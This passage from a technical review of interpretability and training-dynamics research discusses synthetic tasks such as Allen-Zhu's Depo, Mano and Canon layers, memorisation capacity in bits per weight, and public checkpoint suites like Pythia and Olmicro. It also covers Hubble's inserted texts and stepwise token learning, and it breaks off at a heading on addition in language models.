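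Controls can reveal when a probe's score overstates what a network has learned. Balcells and colleagues' simplified sequences show how high the score can be without long-range structure in the data, and the random version of Othello-GPT shows how much of the board a probe can recover from the list of moves alone. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* evaluates its decision trees partly against features that other probes find. This checks whether the two methods agree, but both could share the same error.

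In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) similarly proposes using artificial networks to test the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network and change any connection, which they can't do in an animal. Work on artificial networks has already cast doubt on some standard assumptions. For example, neuroscientists have long paid attention to neurons that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus, but artificial networks with strongly selective units sometimes perform worse.

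Lindsay prefers to test methods on trained networks whose workings nobody knows yet. A researcher who knows the answer may steer the analysis towards it, and neat test cases favour methods that find neat mechanisms. She would judge a method by whether its explanation correctly predicts the results of new experiments. But an explanation can predict those results and still miss a second mechanism, an omission that researchers would detect if they already knew the network's mechanisms. Blind tests could combine the two approaches by having one group build networks with known mechanisms and another analyse them without seeing the answers.

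## Using synthetic tasks to compare architectures, training stages and capacity

Researchers also use synthetic tasks to compare ways of building and training neural networks. Such comparisons are difficult with natural text because good designs often differ by only a couple of percentage points, and changing the random seed alone can shift a score by more than that. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, trained a 1.3-billion-weight transformer on 100 billion tokens of web text with eight seeds. Scores on most benchmarks varied by 1 to 4 points between seeds, and by 8 or 9 points on two tests of finding information in a document. Much of this variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed.

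If the scores of eight runs span 3 points, their standard deviation is about 1 point. A researcher would need about eight runs of each architecture for a 1-point difference in mean score to reach two standard errors.

Natural text also mixes skills. According to Allen-Zhu, networks like Mamba often reach a low loss early in training because they memorise quickly, yet they do poorly on complex reasoning. Other skills don't appear at all at this scale, so nobody can compare architectures on them. A task that isolates one skill and offers plenty of practice at every level of difficulty can produce gaps between architectures as large as 90% against 5%.

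### Five tasks for five skills

Allen-Zhu trains a new network from random weights for each task. In every task except Capo and Lano, the network must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

| Task | Skill | Example | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Following a chain of links | Given C→A, B→D, A→B, D→C, the third item after A is C | 8 steps among 375 items, or 16 among 125 with longer names |
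| Brevo | Tracing everything an item depends on | Given A→C, B→C, C→D, B→E, the answer for D is A, B, C | 110 items |
| Capo | Memorising facts | An invented person's birth date, university and employer | 2 million people |
| Mano | Calculating with memorised arithmetic | + × 5 6 − 4 9 means (5×6)+(4−9), which is 2 modulo 23 | 16 operations |
| Lano | Following a grammar | Strings of 1s, 2s and 3s built by nested rules | 1,000 tokens |

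The training data for Depo include questions of every length up to the maximum, and smaller problems are more common than larger ones, so a network can learn to answer one-step questions before two-step ones. In Capo, each biography appears 100 times with different wording, and the score is the number of bits of factual information the network stores per weight.

For the other four tasks, Allen-Zhu used three levels of difficulty and four network sizes, with 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768. He trained each combination with four learning rates and reported the best result. For Mano, he used two seeds per learning rate, so the reported results are the best of eight runs. All architectures received the same data in the same order.

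These networks are small, but each run uses between 5 and 74 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, one architecture's full set of synthetic runs, excluding Capo, takes about as much computation as three runs of the 1.3-billion-weight network on natural text. That is less than the eight runs needed to detect a 1-point difference on one benchmark, and the synthetic runs give results for several skills.

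Scoring accounts for some of the large gaps between architectures. On Brevo and Lano, an answer with any error scores zero, so a small difference in accuracy per token can become a large difference in score. Allen-Zhu also used KL divergence to compare the networks' predictions on Lano with the grammar's exact probabilities, and the architectures ranked the same way. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring, though the size of the gaps may.

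### Canon layers

The first half of an induction head uses an attention layer only to copy information from the previous position. Allen-Zhu's Canon layer does this directly. If $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, the layer computes

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i},$$

where the four $w_i$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The name comes from the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. A block of a transformer has four places for the layer: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward part, and inside it.

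Using all four Canon layers adds less than 0.5% to the weights of the small networks. For the 1.3-billion-weight network, Allen-Zhu reports 0.0063%, but this seems to count only one of its 24 blocks, and the total is about 0.15%. In his implementation, the layers slow each training update by more than 10%. He compares networks after equal numbers of updates, so those with Canon layers get more computing time.

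The largest gain is on Depo. A standard transformer trained on questions of up to eight steps had almost no success even at four steps, while one with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. When training went up to 16 steps, the standard transformer failed completely and the one with Canon layers did well. The standard transformer could answer four-step questions when it was trained on nothing longer, so the depth a network reaches depends on which questions it was trained on. The two to four times greater reasoning depth that Allen-Zhu reports is therefore a ratio between the maximum lengths he chose for training (8 and 16 against 4).

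A Canon layer can replace one attention layer in looking up a single link, but needing one fewer attention layer is too small a difference to explain such a gain. Adding Canon layers to the first block alone produced only a small part of the improvement. In some runs, networks with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions equally fast and differed only on longer ones.

Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers help because they give the gradient a short path back to earlier positions. To learn the next step, a network has to adjust features at those positions and in lower layers. He accepts that a standard transformer could eventually catch up. The experiments give stronger evidence for faster learning of later steps than for the gradient explanation. A more direct test of that explanation would keep the neighbouring vectors in the forward calculation but block the gradient from flowing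 back through them.

### Comparing architectures on equal terms

Allen-Zhu also tested three architectures that process long inputs more cheaply than a transformer by compressing the past into a memory of fixed size. Gated Linear Attention (GLA) stores keys and values in a matrix,

$$M_t=\alpha_tM_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,$$

which is an associative memory whose older contents fade. Gated DeltaNet also removes part of what it had stored under a key before it writes a new value. The third is Mamba2, a later version of Mamba.

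In their published forms, Mamba2 did much better than GLA. But Mamba2 includes a small convolution that mixes neighbouring positions, much like a Canon layer. Without it, Mamba2 fell to GLA's level, and GLA with Canon layers matched or beat the original Mamba2. So most of Mamba2's advantage came from the convolution rather than from a better memory. The convolution may also have affected the earlier comparison of Mamba with a transformer in the Bayesian wind tunnels, since Mamba normally includes it too.

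When every architecture had Canon layers, the transformers could follow longer chains and were somewhat better at the grammar task, while the fixed-memory networks stored about 40% more facts. The differences in breadth and arithmetic were smaller, with Mamba2 behind on breadth and GLA behind on arithmetic.

Allen-Zhu attributes the short chains to errors in storing and retrieving links, which accumulate over several steps. Lack of memory doesn't explain the short chains, because a list of 75 links takes about 2,000 bits and Mamba2's twelve layers carry about 1.2 million numbers from one position to the next. If each step were right 95% of the time, however, eight steps in a row would be right 66% of the time. Accumulated errors can explain a near-total failure only if they are much more frequent than that, or if unreliable early steps also prevent the network from learning later ones.

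### The check on natural text

To see whether the results hold outside the synthetic tasks, Allen-Zhu trained versions of these architectures with about 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from two collections of web text. He used two learning rates for the transformers and three for the others, and took the best score on each benchmark. He repeated runs with different seeds for only one transformer, so the variation between its runs has to be used to estimate the variation for all the other models.

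Several large effects reappeared. Canon layers raised a transformer without position encodings to the level of one with them, and GLA to the level of Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet. Removing the convolution from Mamba2 again lowered it to GLA's level. The fixed-memory networks were worse than transformers at retrieving information, even from short passages. This result is more convincing because the fixed-memory networks were given an advantage: their best result was picked from one more learning rate.

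But the check did not confirm the main result for standard transformers, which scored about the same with and without Canon layers. It couldn't test their reasoning depth either. In a simple two-step test, the text gave three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of those others, every network scored between 30% and 36%, about what guessing among the three years would give.

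One result from the synthetic tasks did not carry over to natural text. Removing the convolution from Gated DeltaNet ruined its performance on Mano and Lano but hardly affected its scores on natural-text benchmarks. Either those benchmarks barely use the skills these tasks test, or the networks hadn't learned them yet.

The check therefore supports some large differences between architectures at a modest scale, but can't confirm the smaller ones. Allen-Zhu reports preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, in which Canon layers clearly improve standard transformers. If these results are confirmed, the synthetic tasks will have predicted a difference that the smaller check was too noisy to detect.

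### Does the best design for each skill win on a mixture?

When no architecture is best at everything, the ranking on mixed data depends on how often each skill matters. Suppose 1% of tokens require several steps of reasoning. Design A's loss is 1 bit lower than design B's on each of these tokens, and B's is 0.02 bits lower than A's on each of the others. Averaged over all tokens, A's advantage is 0.01 bits and B's is 0.0198 bits, so B has the lower average loss even though A is far better at reasoning.

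Even a design that performs best on every task separately might not perform best on a mixture. A network trained only on Depo can devote all its weights to following links, while one trained on text has to divide them among many skills, which may compete as memorising and in-context learning do in the character task. Researchers could test this by training each architecture on all five tasks at once, in varying proportions, and checking whether the separate results predict the combined ones. They would still know the correct answers because the experiment needs no natural text.

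The mix of difficulties in the training data also matters. Depo includes questions with every intermediate number of steps, whereas natural text may contain many one-step questions, few two-step ones and occasional harder ones. An architecture that learns well from a smooth progression of difficulty is not necessarily the best at learning from data with gaps. Allen-Zhu argues that training data will improve and come to resemble his tasks. In this sense, his rankings are a forecast of how architectures will compare when trained on better data.

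Rankings also depend on how long the networks train. Allen-Zhu says his results show how quickly networks acquire skills, not what they could ultimately learn. This applies even to Capo, which is described as a test of capacity. With 1,000 exposures to each biography instead of 100, most differences between architectures disappear, so the 40% advantage of the fixed-memory networks may mean only that they memorise faster. Mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward parts, are an extreme case. In 100 exposures, one with 32 experts learned about a tenth as many facts as an ordinary transformer, although such networks can hold a great deal of knowledge.

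Tuning can also change the result of a comparison. In the public code for GLA, the default scale of the random starting weights changed from 0.02 to 0.006 for some weeks in 2025, and Allen-Zhu found that the smaller value made the network worse. Someone who downloaded the code in that period would have underrated the architecture. On Mano, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones even when each score was the best of eight runs, so a single unexpected ranking on that task is weak evidence.

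### Pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning

Training a commercial language model starts with pre-training on a large body of text. Mid-training continues with the same objective on a narrower selection of text. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this stage teaches new reasoning or only makes existing abilities more reliable.

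Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data in all three stages. Their generator builds a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic, then describes it as a word problem. For example, a zoo might have 3 lions and twice as many elephants, and the question is how many animals it has. The same graph can also become a problem about teachers in schools or visitors to a film festival. This lets the researchers vary the number of operations and the setting separately, though problems with more operations are also longer. A program checks every step of a solution against the graph, and an answer counts as correct only if all the steps are right.

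Every experiment used a transformer with 100 million weights, pre-trained on 10 billion tokens. The first experiment kept pre-training fixed, on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and varied the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning problems.

Zhang and colleagues report pass@1, the success rate of one attempt, and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. Training on much easier or harder problems helped little.

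The training method helps explain why. The network attempts each problem six times and learns from the differences in reward between attempts. With a success rate of 0.1%, 0.6% of these groups of six contain both a success and a failure. That share rises to 97% when the success rate is 50%, and falls to 6% when it is 99%. Problems that the network sometimes solves therefore provide the most information.

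Zhang and colleagues treat a rise in pass@128 as a true gain in capability, but the measure can't fully separate new abilities from rare ones that become common. A network that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%. If training raises its success rate to 5%, its pass@128 rises to 99.9%, even though it could already produce the solution. Sampling more attempts from the network before reinforcement learning would show how much of the improvement comes from making rare solutions common.

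The second experiment varied the pre-training data and held reinforcement learning fixed. The data included problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. When problems from the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

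This 1% threshold does not hold generally. In another experiment, the second setting also made up only 0.1% of pre-training, but its problems had up to 20 operations. The skill then carried over even when reinforcement learning included no problems from that setting. The content of the rare examples evidently matters as well as their number.

To compare mid-training with reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues gave them different shares of a fixed amount of computation. They convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens,

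$$T_{\mathrm{RL}}=\tfrac53\,N\,r\,L,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $r=6$ the attempts per problem and $L=2{,}048$ the assumed length. By this formula, 100 updates with 1,024 problems each cost 2.1 billion tokens. The main text compares them with 1 billion tokens of mid-training, although a table in the appendix gives both the same budget. The formula also charges every attempt for the maximum length, so it overstates the cost of reinforcement learning when solutions are short.

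Using 20% of the token budget for reinforcement learning and the rest for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% for reinforcement learning was best on harder ones. For pass@128 on the harder problems, 80% was best with a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, and 100% was best with 8.4 billion or more. Mid-training therefore helped most when the budget was small or the first attempt had to be right.

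In a further experiment, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on the harder problems by 4 to 5 points. These results could plausibly reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since studies that test well-practised problems should find less improvement than studies that test problems just beyond them. However, the results all come from one network size and one family of arithmetic problems.

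### How many bits can a weight store?

Two careful measurements of memorisation capacity differ by almost a factor of two, although capacity seems easier to measure than reasoning because the generator determines exactly how much information the data contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, found about 2 bits per weight, even after rounding each weight to 8 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per weight.

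Allen-Zhu and Li measure the information in their biographies in bits. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it carries 16 bits. The birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The city where the person works adds no bits because it follows from the employer. The wording isn't counted either, but it changes from one exposure to the next, so the network has to store each fact in a form it can retrieve regardless of phrasing.

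Morris and colleagues count every bit of the text. They train on sequences in which each token is a random choice from a fixed vocabulary, so there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. The number of bits memorised is

$$-\log_2p_0(x)+\log_2\hat p(x),$$

where $p_0$ is the generator's probability for a sequence $x$ and $\hat p$ the trained network's. With 2,048 possible tokens, a sequence of 64 tokens contains 704 bits. If the trained network gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, it still leaves 64 bits uncertain and has memorised 640. Morris and colleagues add this up over the dataset and enlarge the dataset until the total stops growing. The plateau is the capacity.

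A single biography shows the difference between the two counts. Suppose each of its six sentences has 50 possible wordings, so the choice of wordings carries about 34 bits. If the network sees only one version of the text and memorises it word for word, Morris and colleagues' method would give about 82 bits, while counting only the facts would give 48. The ratio of 82 to 48 is close to that of 3.6 to 2, but this is a coincidence of assuming 50 wordings. The real gap could also come from the capacity needed to make facts retrievable, or from differences in training and network size.

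Neither figure is a fixed constant. Morris and colleagues' estimates for individual networks range from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per weight. The average is 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the storage for each weight raises measured capacity by only 9%. They define capacity as a maximum over all possible data, but an experiment can try only some data and training methods, so a measured value is a lower bound.

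On real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With still more data, this memorisation declined and the networks relied more on general patterns. Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, although they produced it by enlarging the dataset, whereas grokking in modular addition comes from training longer on the same data.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per weight measure different things, and the lower one is more relevant for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of commercial models from the facts they know, instead treats 3.6 as a refinement of 2 and derives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model that knows 14 billion bits of facts would need at least 7 billion weights at 2 bits each, but only 3.9 billion at 3.6. In practice it would probably need more than 7 billion, because many facts appear too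 rarely in natural text for a network to store them efficiently. Training the same networks on biographies with fixed wording and with changing wording, and measuring capacity by both methods in each case, would show how much of the difference between the figures comes from the definition and how much from the data.

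## Studying large models trained on natural data

A naturally trained model is trained on human-made text or other collected data whose generating process is unknown. Depending on what its developer publishes, researchers can study its outputs, its activations or a series of checkpoints from its training. For example, researchers who estimate a commercial model's size use only its answers to factual questions, because the developer publishes neither the weights nor the training data.

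### What natural data add and take away

Large models trained on natural data are the models people want to understand, so researchers who study them directly don't have to argue that their findings also hold outside a synthetic task, such as one based on an urn or a grammar. These models also have skills that interact. A model may need grammar, memorised facts and arithmetic at once to answer a question about a historical date, whereas Allen-Zhu trained a separate network for each of his five tasks.

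Models trained on natural data also do things that nobody would have thought to build into a generator. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers switched off one part of a language model and found that other parts took over its function. Researchers have also found many independent groups of components doing the same job, and models that follow different procedures for slight variations of one task. Editing one part of a model can sometimes change a fact even when there is strong evidence that the fact is stored elsewhere. A small network trained on a single task may have little room for spare copies, so a researcher who studied only such networks could easily miss these behaviors.

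The main disadvantage of natural data is that researchers have no reference predictor, so a loss of 2 nats per token on web text could be close to the minimum or far above it. They can fit a curve such as $L(t)=kt^{-\alpha}+E$ to the loss and estimate the floor $E$, but the result depends on the formula they chose, and it estimates the loss that this kind of network approaches, which may be higher than the lowest possible loss. Even when the training data is published, researchers can count how often a sentence appears but can't calculate how probable its next word was.

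Large training runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so it is often unclear whether a result depends on the random seed. The leading commercial systems are also mostly closed, and outside researchers can't read or edit activations without the weights or see when a skill appeared without checkpoints from training.

### Public checkpoint suites

A few organisations have released models so that others can study their training. *Pythia* (2023) describes a suite whose designers put consistency ahead of performance. All the models saw the same data in the same order, and researchers can look up which text a model had seen by each checkpoint. The suite now has ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile, an English collection of 300 billion tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000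 updates until the end at 143,000. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) tested eight of the sizes at 18 points in training, without training any new models.

The original Pythia suite has only one run per size. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more at each of the five smallest sizes for *PolyPythias*, to find out how much results depend on the random seed. Including the originals, there are 50 runs at those sizes.

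Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes newer and larger models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers three sizes with thousands of checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* (2025) covers two sizes, with data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. One 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so researchers can study what reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on natural text. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced a suite of smaller models in November 2026.

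| Suite | Model sizes (weights) | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten, from 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million, with ten seeds each | 154 per run, about 7,000 of them new |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | Thousands |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | From every training stage |
| Olmicro | 275, 450 and 810 million, 1.4 and 2.7 billion | 1,707 in total |

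Olmicro is meant as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Even the smallest Olmicro model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. But unlike Pythia's models, which differ only in size, the larger Olmicro models also trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. A difference between two fully trained Olmicro models could come from either size or data. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers, so findings from it may not hold for ordinary transformers. The smallest model takes only about a day to pre-train on a machine with eight current processors, so a university laboratory could train it repeatedly with altered data.

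### What fifty Pythia runs reveal about timing

Van der Wal and colleagues used their runs to test whether models with different seeds learn things at the same point in training. They scored the models on eight multiple-choice tests and trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment.

On the tests that the models could do at all, accuracy improved most after about update 1,000. Probes also began to extract more information from the activations around then, and for most properties this levelled off by about update 10,000. The timing was similar across seeds and model sizes. Only two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million weights, were outliers in final accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Accuracy fell between updates 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. Earlier work attributes this drop to the small models'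 vectors being too narrow for the output layer.

Models trained from different seeds reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for identical answers. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around update 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak may occur because all the models still rely on simple statistics, such as word frequencies, that are the same for every seed.

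Each update covers about 2.1 million tokens, so update 1,000 comes after about 2.1 billion tokens. This is close to the 2.5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form and in-context learning emerges. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that induction heads and several other circuits appear between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training in Pythia models of all sizes. This timing suggests, but does not establish, that induction heads cause the improvement in test scores.

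The 50 runs make it unlikely that the timing is an accident of one seed. They don't show what determines it, because every run used the same collection of text, batch size and learning-rate schedule, any of which might matter. The measurements are also sparse around the change. Van der Wal and colleagues scored the models at updates 512, 1,000 and 3,000, or roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so a change at 2.5 billion tokens would look the same as one at 5 billion.

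More frequent checkpoints would show more precisely when each change happens, but two changes that happen together may still have a common cause. In the same runs, the models began to learn grammatical gender between updates 100 and 1,000, just as they shifted sharply towards choosing male words. Learning gender may have produced the bias, or both changes may have resulted from how often the text mentions men and women. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by changing the proportion of male and female words and training again. For induction heads, a researcher could delay their formation, for instance by freezing part of the attention as Bietti and colleagues did, and check whether the test scores also rise later. A model with 14 million weights is small enough to make this practical, but the study would no longer be observational.

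### Simpler text, random insertions and branched training

Several designs keep natural or nearly natural text but give the researcher some control over it. TinyStories (Eldan and Li, 2023) simplifies the text. It is a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote with words a small child would know. Networks with a few million weights can learn to write such stories fluently, so researchers can train many of them and still study grammar, facts and plot together. The text has no practical reference predictor. Each story had to include randomly chosen words given in its prompt, so the best prediction would have to average over every possible prompt, and the weights of the models that wrote the stories are not public. Simplifying the vocabulary also changes sentence length and subject matter, so comparing TinyStories with ordinary text does not isolate the effect of vocabulary.

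Another design adds known texts to a natural corpus and randomises how often each appears. A model may memorise a sentence because it is simple or because it appeared many times in training. Observation alone can't easily separate these causes, because simple sentences are probably repeated more often. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. This made simple texts no more likely than others to be repeated often. The texts that were never inserted show how well a model does without having seen them.

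The insertions amount to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, so that their counts of those texts would be accurate. They trained eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion weights), amount of training data (100 billion or 500 billion tokens), and presence or absence of the insertions.

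The larger model memorised texts from fewer copies. With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, it could identify a missing detail in a biography almost perfectly when given the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. A single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. Seeing some of a test's questions mostly didn't help models answer the others. On WinoGrande, a pronoun resolution test that Wei and colleagues inserted in two formats, models did worse on questions they had seen in the other format than on questions they had never seen.

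The same number of copies produced less memorisation in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. But a longer run also leaves more time to forget, and their own experiments show that this matters. In six further models with 1 billion weights, they inserted the texts only during part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model that saw them throughout. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens should have the same effect as 80 in 500 billion. Some texts had 64 copies, which is close enough to 80 for a rough test.

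The experiment randomises individual texts. Each training run includes thousands of them, so the estimated effect of extra copies is based on many cases, while the estimated effects of model size and corpus size are based on one run per combination. Inserting the texts in the same run could also mean that one affects how well the model memorises another. To check this, Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each on data with only one category of insertion, and each matched the main model on that category.

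Resuming the training of an open model takes less compute than training one from scratch, and Ai2 lists resumed training among the uses of Olmicro's checkpoints. A researcher can train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint on different data, and any systematic difference between them must then come from the data after that point. One copy should continue on the original data, because restarting can itself disturb training, especially if the developer published the weights but not the optimiser's running averages. The method can't undo what the model learned before the checkpoint, so studying a skill that appears after 2 billion tokens requires an earlier checkpoint.

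### Measuring learning times on text and testing them on arithmetic

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (June 2026), Wang and colleagues pair observation of natural text with a synthetic task to study why a language model's loss falls as a power law, such as the curve with the floor $E$ above. They conclude that a model learns to predict each token in a fairly sudden step, at very different times for different tokens. Averaging over many tokens hides these steps, just as averaging over seeds can.

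They follow individual tokens in their contexts, such as one particular "the" in one document, and fit an S-shaped curve to the loss on each:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\mathrm{post}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness, and $\tau_i$ the learning time, at which the loss is halfway down. If the loss on a token goes from 2.5 to 0.5, it passes 1.5 at $\tau_i$. The rate at which the loss falls is then a pulse centred on $\tau_i$. If all the pulses have about the same shape $g$, and $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times, the average loss $L$ falls at the rate

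$$-\frac{dL}{dt}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

When the pulses are narrow, $p(\tau)$ therefore determines the shape of the loss curve almost entirely. If $p(\tau)$ is proportional to $\tau^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss above its floor falls as $t^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, each doubling of training time reduces the loss above the floor by 29%.

#### The natural-text measurements

Wang and colleagues measured learning times in a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They then measured two counterparts to learning time, the amount of data and the model size at which the loss on a token drops. They used 50 runs of a 290-million-weight mixture-of-experts model on 1 to 35 billion tokens to vary the amount of data, and 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens each, to vary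 model size. The whole project used the equivalent of 1,178 days of computing on a single A100 processor.

On all three axes, the learning times followed an approximate power law, and the formula closely reproduced the rate at which the loss fell. In a check on a much smaller ordinary transformer with 19 million weights, the reconstruction had an $R^2$ between 0.955 and 0.988 across four combinations of data and tokeniser.

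Part of this agreement is expected because the average of many good fits will resemble the average loss. It is more informative that one pulse shape works for all the tokens. Across seven kinds of text, the median drop stayed within 5% of the overall median and the median sharpness within 16%, so the kinds of text differ mainly in when the model learns them. The same tokens also had similar learning times in three runs with different seeds, so random noise in training is unlikely to explain those times.

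The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, and tokens in reasoning, question answering and code last. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that depend on a long context later than those predictable from the last few words. These properties probably overlap in natural text, so the measurements can't show which one delays learning, or whether changing the mix of easy and hard tokens would change the shape of the loss curve.

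#### The synthetic test

Wang and colleagues used Mano, Allen-Zhu's task of arithmetic modulo 23, in which the length of an expression determines its difficulty. They trained an eight-layer transformer for 400,000 updates of 128 examples each, computing the loss only on the answer. In one training set, all lengths from 1 to 10 were equally common. In the other, the frequency of length $L$ was proportional to $1/L^2$, so 65% of the expressions had length 1 and 0.6% had length 10. The network, optimiser and task stayed the same.

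When all lengths were equally common, the network still learned the expressions in order from shortest to longest. The order therefore can't be explained by longer expressions being rarer, a possibility that natural text could not have ruled out. Exact repetition could still contribute. If length counts operations, as in Allen-Zhu's version, there are only 1,587 possible expressions of length 1, and each appeared about 3,200 times in training, while hardly any expression of length 10 appeared twice. For the same reason, nearly every short validation example must also have appeared in the training data, although Wang and colleagues assume that drawing the validation examples with different random seeds prevents this.

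The average loss in this run, where difficulty was spread evenly, fell almost in a straight line. Training a transformer with a standard optimiser therefore doesn't automatically produce a power law. The result also fits the theory, which predicts a different curve when difficulty is spread evenly.

The run with mostly short expressions is less informative than it looks because Wang and colleagues changed the validation set along with the training set. Suppose a network has mastered lengths 1 to 3 and guesses among the 23 answers for longer expressions. Its average loss is 2.19 nats if all lengths are equally common in the validation set and 0.38 if they follow the $1/L^2$ rule. The loss curve would change shape even if the network learned in the same way. Wang and colleagues show that the sum of pulses again matches the loss, but they don't report that the loss became a power law, which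 would be the natural counterpart to the straight line.

They could separate the two effects with data they already have, since they also tested both networks on the same 10,000 expressions, in which all lengths were equally common. They used these only to compare the order in which the two networks learned them. For the 5,955 expressions that both networks learned during the recorded period, the two orders had a correlation of 0.87. Much of that correlation may arise because both networks learned short expressions before long ones, so it is weak evidence about whether the order within one length is also stable.

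#### Changing the data partway through

The best evidence about cause comes from branched training. Wang and colleagues resumed the Mano run after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 updates. In each branch, they moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from expressions learned very early to expressions learned within a chosen range of times. This helped most when the original run had learned the chosen expressions at or soon after the point of resumption. Expressions learned much earlier or much later made little difference, so repeating part of the data more often was not enough by itself.

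With the best-matched expressions, the network reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast at the three points. The individual drops in loss happened earlier but were not steeper, which again fits the idea that the distribution of learning times controls the overall curve.

The same intervention on natural text gave a much smaller gain. Wang and colleagues first trained a model with 290 million weights and estimated learning times for a billion tokens. They then resumed training from update 2,000 with more of the samples in which many tokens had learning times between updates 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. A second version predicted each sample's future loss and adjusted the mix throughout a run of 5 billion tokens. Its speed-up was about 12%.

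These two natural-text runs had only the original mix for comparison. Because learning times differ between kinds of text, choosing samples by learning time also changes how much code, mathematics and web text the model sees, and that change alone might explain the gain. A third run with the same proportions of each kind of text, but with samples chosen at random within each kind, would test this. The difference in the size of the gain is less surprising, because a Mano example has one scored answer with one learning time, whereas a sample of text contains many tokens that the model learns at different times. A sample chosen for the tokens the model is ready to learn therefore also includes many that it already predicts well or can't yet learn.

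## Mechanisms found in small models and looked for in large ones

Wang and colleagues' way of choosing training examples carried over only partly from arithmetic to natural text. Whether a finding from a small model holds in a larger one depends on what is supposed to agree. Two networks can match in four ways, as the urn task illustrates:

- They have the same behaviour if they make the same predictions for the same balls, including the same errors.
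- They have the same representation if they encode the same quantity in the same form, such as the number of red balls along a straight line.
- They have the same algorithm if they reach their predictions through the same intermediate steps, so that changing an intermediate result has the same effect in both.
- They have the same learning curve if their skills appear in the same order or improve in the same way during training.

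A network that counts red balls can make the same predictions as one that counts blue balls, so identical behaviour doesn't imply a shared representation. Even networks that store the same counts can use different algorithms to combine them.

### Addition in language models

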